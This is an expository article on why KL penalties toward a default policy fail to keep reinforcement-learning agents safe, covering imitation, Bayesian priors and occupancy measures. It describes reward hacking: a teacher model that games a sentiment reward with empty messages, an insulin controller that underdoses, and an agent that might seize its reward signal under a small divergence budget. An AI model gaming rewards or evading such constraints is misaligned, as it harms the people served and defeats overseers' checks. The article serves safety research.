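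Inconsistent demonstrations in a state are evidence that the default is a poor guide there, but that evidence is missing when a state has no demonstrations. For states that only the robot visits, Zhao and colleagues rely on a Gaussian network fitted to the operators' actions. Rudner and colleagues saw the variance of this kind of model collapse. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the network's spread can become extremely small during training, and they update it only after operators have supplied 50 new samples. The human takeovers help more directly because they add demonstrations from states the robot has reached.

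When the researchers moved a rubbish bin just as the robot was about to close it, the robot still succeeded in 14 of 15 trials with this approach, against 1 of 15 with the imitation method. But when they moved the knot, success fell from 15 of 15 to 8 of 15, mainly because the gripper, the only part that plain cloning still controlled, failed to close.

### Returning to familiar states, or asking for help

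An agent can still learn to leave unfamiliar states when the default policy gives it no useful guidance there. Watson and colleagues designed a neural network policy that approximates a Gaussian process, so its action distribution becomes uniform far from the training data. They then use the cloned policy to define a reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the clone's probability density for an action to the uniform density. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and the clone has a standard deviation σ0 of 0.1 in a familiar state, the demonstrated action earns about 2.1 and an action 0.4 away earns about −5.9. In an unfamiliar state the two densities are equal, so every action earns zero, which is less than the agent would earn by taking the demonstrated action in a familiar state.

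The agent can therefore gain by returning to states where it can earn positive rewards. Watson and colleagues combine this reward with a KL penalty toward the clone. When they used a penalty toward the uniform distribution instead, training tended to diverge.

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. They froze pi-0.5 and averaged its actions with those of a smaller trained policy. The success rate reached at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks, and rose from 14% to 92% on a threading task. A comparison agent that started from the same cloned policy, but used an ordinary task reward and no penalty toward the clone, did worse on all six. A physical robot pushed a cube along a track with nearly perfect success after about 28 minutes of practice.

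The method does not rely on a hand-written reward in unfamiliar states, but the agent still has to find its way back by trial and error, which may be unacceptable on a real hard shoulder. The method also reinforces the demonstrators' faults, such as hesitation. Watson and colleagues add that the network only approximates the desired behaviour outside the demonstration data, so an agent may find and exploit false rewards there. They reduce this risk by correcting the reward with data collected during training.

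Another option is to ask for help. Keller and colleagues apply the Gaussian-process variance formula to the internal representations of a trained robot policy, without changing its actions. When the variance is high, the system can request new demonstrations, which then lower the variance. It can also hand control to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper in the experiments.

But unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to danger. Some changes that the method detected almost perfectly lowered the robot's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Handing control to the stronger policy helped only when that policy could handle the situation better. The stronger policy always took over before the task began, so the tests don't show whether a robot could get help in time once it was already in trouble.

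## Unfamiliar states where the default policy leaves too much open

A default policy that spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar states also keeps the KL penalty for harmful actions low there. In the earlier four-action example, an agent could swerve every time with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, although both recorded drivers had braked.

In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideally careful imitator leaves too much open in unfamiliar states.

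### Closeness does not chain

Imitation training makes KL(trusted‖default) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖default) small. Together these don't guarantee that the agent is close to the trusted policy, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Distances on a map do obey it, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to prove that an agent can match a default policy that is close to a trusted policy and still have infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, the default gives heads a probability of 1%, and the agent copies the default exactly. Then KL(trusted‖default) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, and KL(agent‖default) is zero. But KL(agent‖trusted) is infinite, because the agent can produce heads, which has zero probability under the trusted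 coin. KL(agent‖trusted) would still be infinite if the default gave heads a probability of one in a billion.

The infinite value overstates the danger of this agent, which lands heads only 1% of the time. The practical worry is an agent that raises that probability, like the earlier car that always stops on the ramp. A designer therefore needs to know how much probability a good imitator must assign to actions the trusted people would never take.

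### Imitation by Bayes's rule

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. After each recorded action, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the policies' predictions.

Suppose one candidate drives carefully in all weather, and another drives carefully until the first snowfall and then blocks the nearest on-ramp. If the recordings contain no snow, both candidates predict every recorded action equally well. Each new recording then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so even ten years of careful driving leaves the ratio between them unchanged. When snow falls, the imitator must still give some probability to blocking the ramp.

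How much the default policy leaves open in an unfamiliar state depends on the prior. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s. It considers every policy that a computer program could produce and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This weighting makes precise the idea that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The description length K of a policy, an event or a number is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.

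The imitator is a weighted average of candidates, so if a candidate has weight w, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the candidate gives it. An agent that follows that candidate therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln(1/w), however many actions it takes. This is also why the penalty was at most ln n for a default shared among n tasks.

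Most of the divergence comes early. In the following example, the candidate that switches plans has a weight of 0.001 when the snow starts. The agent follows its plan, and at each step a careful driver would take the same action one time in ten.

| Step after the snow starts | Default's probability for the agent's action | Divergence at this step (nats) | Total so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 2.29 | 2.29 |
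| 2 | 10.9% | 2.22 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 1.70 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 55.0% | 0.60 | 6.81 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 0.09 | 6.90 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 6.91 |

After five steps, careful driving explains the car's behaviour poorly, and the default policy has shifted nearly all its weight to the plan. It now assigns high probability to the agent's misbehaviour, so the penalty for continuing is close to zero. The total penalty can never exceed ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

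### The theorem

Theorem 1 in Cohen and colleagues applies this reasoning to plans that earn a lot of reward. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall. Once E happens, there is a policy that earns as close to the maximum reward as we like, judged by the agent's own predictions of the world, and whose total KL divergence from the Bayesian default is at most Δ · ln 2 nats, where

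Δ = K(E) + K(reward function) + K(target) + d.

The target is a number that sets how good a plan must be for a search program to stop looking. The constant d is the length of the remaining code, which includes a search through possible plans. The paper gives the bound as Δ/ln 2, which also holds but is about twice as large as the proof requires.

The proof has five steps.

1. Take any candidate policy and write a twin that behaves identically until E happens. After E, the twin searches for a high-reward plan and follows it. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits.
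2. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the twin's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Since E has never happened, the twin and the original have made the same predictions. The data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. This holds for every candidate, and the candidates' weights sum to one. The twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. After E, all the twins follow the same plan. The default thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the plan gives it, and the logarithm of that ratio is at most Δ · ln 2.

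Δ does not depend on how the trusted people behave or on how long the agent goes on acting. The plan can be one no demonstrator would ever consider. An agent with a KL budget can also copy the default until E occurs and still have its whole budget left, because by the chain rule copying the default adds nothing to the KL divergence.

The theorem shows that an agent can follow high-reward plans with little KL divergence from the default policy, which is harmful only if those plans are bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that they often would be bad if the agent were very capable and acting in the real world, because it might get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. In a board game, where the score is what the designer wants, the same result would be desirable.

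The size of Δ matters too. Cohen and colleagues call d small but do not estimate it. A budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text, and no planning program is that short. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the limit would be 693 nats, and a budget well below that might still rule the plan out. But 693 nats spread over a million decisions is 0.0007 nats per decision, so an agent that acts for a long time could make the switch while staying extremely close to the default on average.

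### Why more data helps so slowly

More recordings do rule out some candidates. If the data include snow and the drivers stay careful, a candidate that stops being careful when it snows loses its weight. A candidate that stops being careful only when it snows during an eclipse keeps its weight, and its description is only slightly longer. Each bit added to the description of the simplest new event raises the limit by 0.69 nats.

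Cohen and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". Most large numbers take many digits to specify, but a few, such as a million or 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, and there is always a larger one still to come.

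Such an event may lie so far ahead that a particular agent never reaches it, so the proposition alone doesn't show that every agent will soon get an opportunity. Cohen and colleagues cite driverless cars as evidence that new situations are common in practice, since the cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also suggest comparing the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest one last month. The recent event probably takes only slightly longer to describe.

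### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's default policy. A small sentiment model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. How positive a student sounds is a plausible proxy for good teaching, as long as the teacher behaves like an ordinary teacher.

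The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of divergence. It stopped restraining the teacher once the teacher found a strategy with enough reward, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the teacher learned nothing. They therefore switched to a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, the teacher's network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that amount. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent had learned to get much less reward than the others.

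The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, or 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation. For example, if a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and scored 1 while an empty one took 10 tokens and scored 0.5, a conversation of empty exchanges would score twice as much in total as a friendly one of the same length.

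Both teachers used most of their KL budget in the first few messages. With 20 nats, the teacher firmly established silence, after which each further empty message added very little divergence. It also used part of its budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and had only moderate success at keeping the conversation empty. This resembles the snow example, where the first few actions account for nearly all of the divergence.

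Cohen and colleagues then trained the teachers further on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A longer conversation contains more text after the switch. The researchers conclude that engineers should watch total divergence instead of divergence per token.

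They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judge called the first teacher better | Judge called the first teacher more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against the default | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the default | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If we take the judge's preference as the true reward, both trained teachers did much worse than the default. The larger budget made the teacher worse still.

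Models can keep the penalty low in similar ways in other kinds of training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers language models that earn reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. Because the penalty is summed over tokens, changing a long chain of reasoning adds much more to it than changing only the few tokens of the answer. The penalty therefore favours a model that keeps its reasoning mostly unchanged and settles on one popular answer, whether or not it is correct.

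### From ideal induction to real models

The theorem concerns a default that no computer can run, and the experiment used Mixtral, which is not explicitly Bayesian. Mixtral was trained to minimise KL(data‖model), which is also a Bayesian imitator's goal, but that doesn't mean it weighs every short program. Cohen and colleagues cite the argument of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise treats ideal induction as a simplified model of the simplicity bias found in large networks. These are reasons to take the theorem seriously, but the proof requires more than a general preference for simplicity. The default must give noticeable probability to a demonstrator who suddenly starts searching for the highest reward, and a search that takes a few lines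 of code may not be simple for a neural network.

The experiment doesn't test that step. Silence probably earns close to the maximum reward in this setting, but it is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The teacher also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The result supports the narrower claim that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple, inhuman pattern and then follow it with almost no KL penalty.

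It is less clear how far Mixtral's predictions were from the behaviour of the people it imitates. A real transcript that already contains five empty messages may well continue with more, so the low KL penalty for staying silent could reflect an accurate prediction. Cohen and colleagues rely on the penalty for starting to send empty messages. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even this share of recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." That is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

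Sampling directly from the same default is much safer. If a bad candidate has a weight of one in a thousand, an imitator acts on it about one time in a thousand, while an agent trained for reward can act on it every time. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that very advanced imitators of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their concern here is what reinforcement learning does with a default that is acceptable on its own.

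One LessWrong reader raised a different objection to Cohen and colleagues, suggesting that a designer who can extend a reward to new situations should also be able to extend a model of normal behaviour to them. Another reader replied that rewards often extend further, because we can recognise a cure for malaria or a won game of chess even if no person would have thought of the steps towards it. This is a good argument for using rewards, but it also means that the penalty is based on the least reliable information where the reward is most useful.

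A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people hardly notice but that make a classifier mislabel them. The reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. Summarising two sets of texts can never increase the KL divergence between them, so a second penalty would add little if its default came from summarising Mixtral's own conversations, unless it were weighted more heavily per nat. It could help if engineers trained a separate model on summaries of real conversations and used that as the default.

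### Total variation is worse

Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, an obvious alternative to KL divergence for measuring closeness, works worse, even when the default is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event.

Suppose the total variation distance between the agent and the default policy may not exceed 0.05. The agent can then move 5% of its probability away from low-reward behaviour. The distance is the same whichever behaviour receives that probability, so the agent gets the most reward by putting all of it on the behaviour with the highest reward. The paper's second theorem shows that if an agent under this kind of limit takes an action more often than the default does, that action must maximise the flawed reward.

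KL divergence does distinguish between the agent's choices, since it rises much more when a very rare action becomes plausible. If the trusted policy never takes an action and the default policy copies it perfectly, any finite KL cap rules the action out, while the total variation cap lets the agent take it 5% of the time. So Cohen and colleagues keep KL divergence and change the default policy.

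### A pessimistic imitator

The proposal comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it, rather than averaging the candidates' predictions. A candidate counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely candidates, so a smaller α counts more candidates as plausible.

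Suppose a car reaches some roadworks and two candidates remain plausible, with equal weights.

| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Keep going | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities sum to 0.7, so with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. An agent that always swerves has a divergence of 2.3 nats from the averaged default, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic default because one plausible candidate never swerves.

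The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let π be the agent, ν the pessimistic default and μ the true trusted policy. If μ is among the plausible candidates, then

ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a, so ln[π(a)/ν(a)] ≥ ln[π(a)/μ(a)].

Averaging over the agent's actions gives KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic default is therefore also within 10 nats of the trusted people's policy, and it cannot take an action they would never take. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A large budget can still be unsafe, since a policy 10 nats from the trusted one can make a one-in-a-million accident probable.

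This works only if the true policy stays on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. If w is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, α has to be one in a hundred million or less.

### What asking for help costs

The pessimistic default can be very restrictive for an agent that must always act. In the roadworks example, even an agent that does nothing suspicious has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, per decision. Over 100 such decisions, the minimum total is about 36 nats. The agent therefore needs the option of declining to act, preferably with a person available to take over.

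Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that requests for help become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking tends to zero, although the total number of requests may still be infinite. The bound itself is too large to be useful. With four actions and the values of w and α above, it would permit the imitator to ask for help at every one of its first 10³² steps.

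Their toy example went far better. An imitator stood in for a travel agent who uses four yes-or-no features to tell a restaurant team what three fussy clients want. The imitator started with about half a million candidate policies. A client would quit once confident that the recommendations did not match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, the imitator consulted the travel agent 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs. However, the candidates were set up to include the travel agent's true policy, and a list of candidates is unlikely to include the true policy of a real person.

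A reader of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the 2021 paper, described a case in which frequent requests are unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates and 1,000 decisions, and at each decision a different candidate disagrees with the other 999. At one of these decisions, the dissenter is the true candidate and all the others recommend a catastrophe. A safe imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w, and for a realistic description of a person, w could be extremely small.

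Another reader suggested a way for the imitator to ask for help less often. Suppose the treacherous candidates, which imitate well until they cause harm, have a combined prior weight of at most ε. If the candidates favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, the treacherous ones cannot have changed which action is favoured, so the imitator can act without asking. For a deterministic demonstrator with two possible actions, this needs roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/w requests. The first commenter accepted the calculation but thought there was a significant chance that ε/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

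One of the paper's authors replied that the worst case is far-fetched, because most wrong candidates fail early and in large groups. A single paragraph of text would rule out at least half of the candidates that started with more weight than the true one. The authors agree that after this early phase, the number of requests depends on the ratio of the treacherous candidates' weight to the true candidate's weight. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that ratio.

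Asking for help also has to be safe. A car can't always stop on a motorway and wait for an answer, and Cohen and colleagues mention that many cautious systems could halt at the same moment. Even if help is always available, the agent can only move a limited distance from what people would do. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and do not claim the best possible performance.

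### Attempts to make pessimism practical

Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator exactly, because it has to compare every candidate program. An obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

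The paper's theorem suggests another difficulty with taking the minimum across the group of models. If each model were a careful Bayesian average, it would give the high-reward plan at least 2^(−Δ) of the probability the plan needs, so the minimum would too. Taking the minimum helps only if the models assume different accounts of the demonstrator, including one that excludes the plan.

The closest workable method is consensus sampling, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It combines k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with a probability equal to

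(average of the s lowest probabilities for the answer) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to R times, and abstains if it accepts none. Under any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. When s and R are both 1, each answer's probability is exactly the lowest that any model assigns it, which is the pessimistic rule applied to a whole answer.

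Abstaining less often means accepting more risk. Suppose two of three models are safe and share at least 20% of their probability. If an unsafe answer could be up to R times as likely as under the safe models, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Lowering that bound to about 12% requires R = 20.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. However, the other two sources were the same image model, so they agreed by design. Separately trained language models may share very little probability over a long answer, and the method then nearly always abstains. Kalai and colleagues consider this a central limitation and suggest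 that short or tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas, are more promising.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the request for help but changes the trigger, so that the agent consults a mentor when a state is unlike any it has seen. The paper assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity fades. The agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor then goes to zero, as does its rate of asking, even when some mistakes are permanent. But progress can be very slow if states have many dimensions. For n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 in one dimension and over 500,000 in ten.

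The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* is pessimistic about reward rather than about the demonstrator's actions. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations where it can't rule out low ones. It hands control to a mentor at random times to explore, and whenever it loses confidence that rewards will stay high.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a predictor to cover all plausible hypotheses so that it avoids overconfidence. As the default in a KL penalty, such a predictor would leave open the possibilities that Theorem 1 relies on. The paper instead proposes using it to reject actions even when they are dangerous under only some sufficiently plausible readings of a safety rule. One such reading can be enough to block an action, just as the pessimistic imitator excludes swerving if one candidate gives it zero probability.

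## Small changes in action that lead to very different states

An agent can stay close to the default policy in every decision and still end up in a state the default would almost never reach, because small departures in the same direction can add up. This can happen even if the default is a perfect copy of careful people and every state is familiar.

Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent controls a patient's insulin. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy reward measures the cost of the insulin. An agent trained on the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the default policy does, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

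### A controller that gives three per cent less

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the default gives a dose every five minutes, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent's doses have the same spread but a mean of 0.97, so its KL divergence from the default is 0.03²/(2 · 0.1²), or 0.045 nats per dose.

The patient's glucose starts at 120 milligrams per decilitre, and the healthy range is 70 to 180. Each missing unit of insulin raises glucose by 50, and between doses the body removes 1% of any excess above 120.

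| Doses given | KL divergence per dose (nats) | Total KL divergence (nats) | Average glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 134 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 215 |
| 300 | 0.045 | 13.5 | 263 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 45 | 270 |

The shortfall adds 1.5 to the patient's glucose at each dose. Glucose stops rising at 270, where the body removes 1.5 between doses. Under the default policy, random variation in the doses gives glucose a standard deviation of about 35, so it is in the healthy range about 88% of the time. Under the agent, once glucose has settled, it is in that range only 0.6% of the time.

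The occupancy measure captures this difference. It gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. A policy's expected reward per step, discounted in the same way, is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward whenever the reward depends only on the state and action. In the insulin example, the KL divergence between the two settled glucose distributions is about 9 nats, 200 times the divergence for a single dose.

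### What a cap on total divergence would do

This is consistent with the chain rule, under which a small total KL divergence limits every outcome of an episode. The agent's total reaches 45 nats after 1,000 doses, far too large to limit anything. If the total were capped at 1 nat, the agent could not push average glucose above about 170 at any moment, however it distributed the shortfall.

Such a budget also blocks useful changes. Suppose an agent correctly learns that a patient needs 3% less insulin. Giving the right dose for 30 days would require a total divergence of 389 nats. The total also grows when the changes have little effect on the patient. A controller that alternated between 3% too much and 3% too little would keep average glucose within 1 of its normal level, but would diverge from the default by the same 0.045 nats per dose as the harmful controller. A penalty on the states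 the patient reaches can distinguish these two controllers.

### The correlation and the bound

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy leads to a guarantee about such a penalty. The definition requires a positive correlation r between the true reward R and the proxy R̃ over the default's occupancy measure, but the two rewards can differ by any amount in states that the default rarely visits.

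Let J(π, R) be the expected reward of policy π, and let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the default. If the agent never does anything that the default has no chance of doing, then

[J(π, R) − J(π0, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π0, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) }.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the default's (the average squared difference between their ratio and 1, under the default).

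The proof of the bound rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the default. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, R̃ − r·R, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the default's occupancy measure to the agent's can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore add at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the agent's proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

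Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the agent's proxy reward is one standard deviation above the default's. Then its true reward must be at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations above the default's. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the bound would be −0.25, so the agent might be worse than the default. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* proves a tighter bound, which raises the guaranteed gain in the first case from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations.

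The objective derived from the bound is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²). Copying the default gives a penalised gain of zero, so a policy that exactly maximises this objective cannot have a lower true reward than the default, but it may not have a higher one. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the default under both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

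### Why a penalty on actions cannot give this bound

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities have no comparable guarantee. The theorem covers KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and a wide family of similar measures, averaged over the steps of an episode and scaled by any increasing function. For every such penalty and every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy has a higher penalised score than the default but a lower true reward.

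The proof uses an environment with a good state and a bad state. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. Once the agent moves to the bad state, it stays there. Two other states, which the agent cannot affect, make the proxy and the true reward positively correlated overall.

If γ is 0.99 and the default leaves the good state 1% of the time, an agent that leaves 2% of the time has a divergence of only 0.0039 nats per decision there. But the default spends half of its time in these two states in the good one, while the agent spends only a third. If everything happens ten times more slowly, so that γ is 0.999 and the probabilities of leaving are 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares of time stay almost the same, but the divergence per decision falls to 0.0004 nats. For any fixed penalty coefficient, a slow enough environment makes the penalty negligible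 compared with the proxy reward.

By contrast, the total divergence for an episode that starts in the good state is about 0.2 nats at both speeds, so a tight enough KL budget would still limit the damage. The usual penalty would not, because it stays at about 0.2β while the proxy reward for a long stay in the bad state keeps growing.

### Why rare states cost more under chi-squared

Let d be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's occupancy of a state–action pair to the default's. Over the agent's visits, KL divergence is the average of d, and chi-squared divergence is the average of eᵈ − 1. As d increases, the quantity being averaged grows linearly for KL and exponentially for chi-squared.

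Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time in a state that the default visits one time in a million. The ratio of these frequencies is 10,000, and the state adds 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence. If the default visited the state one time in a billion, the state would add 0.16 to the KL divergence and 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The square root in the objective reduces these numbers, but the penalty still grows exponentially with d.

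In the insulin example, a 3% shortfall gives a settled KL divergence of 9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 60 million. Halving the shortfall to 1.5% reduces these to 2.2 nats and 87.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A policy network outputs action probabilities directly, but how often a policy visits each state of a complex simulator has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the agent's occupancy measure to the default's with a discriminator, a network trained to tell which policy produced a given state–action pair. Training uses equal numbers of pairs from the agent and the default. If a certain pair comes from the agent nine times out of ten, the best prediction is odds of 9 to 1, which is also the ratio of the two occupancy measures for that pair. The discriminator outputs the logarithm of those odds, which is an estimate of d.

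The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeatedly collects episodes from both policies, trains the discriminator, subtracts a penalty from each reward, and updates the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty for a pair is λ · eᵈ/√χ², where both d and χ² are estimates.

In the glucose simulator, the estimates of d were close to the true values. But the exponential sometimes became so large that training could not continue, so the researchers limited the size of the penalty and ignored the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Limiting the penalty weakens it in the rarest states, where the theorem most depends on it.

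### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the on-ramp problem, the default was a clone of a standard model of human driving. The pandemic agent set the level of lockdown, its proxy left out the political cost, and its default imitated real and hand-written government strategies. The glucose default was a clone of a conventional controller. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from one with 8 billion. In the small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a spot where every tomato appeared to be watered.

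The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
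| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst of the hacking. In glucose control, though, neither penalty on actions beat the default at any of the 21 settings tested. Switching to occupancy recovered most of the possible improvement, and it made little difference whether the measure was KL or chi-squared. In the tomato world, the choice of divergence mattered more. (The paper's full results include a better score of 7.32 for KL on occupancy there, which is still well below 9.17.)

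The ordinary penalty, KL on actions, succeeded most clearly in traffic, where it beat the default policy at every coefficient over a fortyfold range. This is probably because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp, so stopping stands out, whereas giving a little less insulin looks normal each time.

In the pandemic simulator, a penalty on states alone did better than one on states and actions. The state-only penalty scored −10.24 with KL, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between the default policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

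Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat the glucose default at only three of the seven coefficients tested. At the largest coefficient, it scored −113.3, much worse than the default's −72.6. In theory, that coefficient is large enough for any positive r, so the exact optimum could not have done worse than the default. The failure must come from imperfect training or estimation, or from visits to states that the default never reaches.

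### Single replies and agents with tools

The language model has no separate results for occupancy because the two kinds of penalty are the same for single replies. A chatbot that writes one reply doesn't affect which prompt it receives, so the prompt's probability cancels from the ratio of the occupancy measures, leaving only the ratio of the reply's probabilities. For KL divergence, the penalties are also the same if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given piece of text. In the glucose simulator, by contrast, many different sequences of doses can lead to the same reading.

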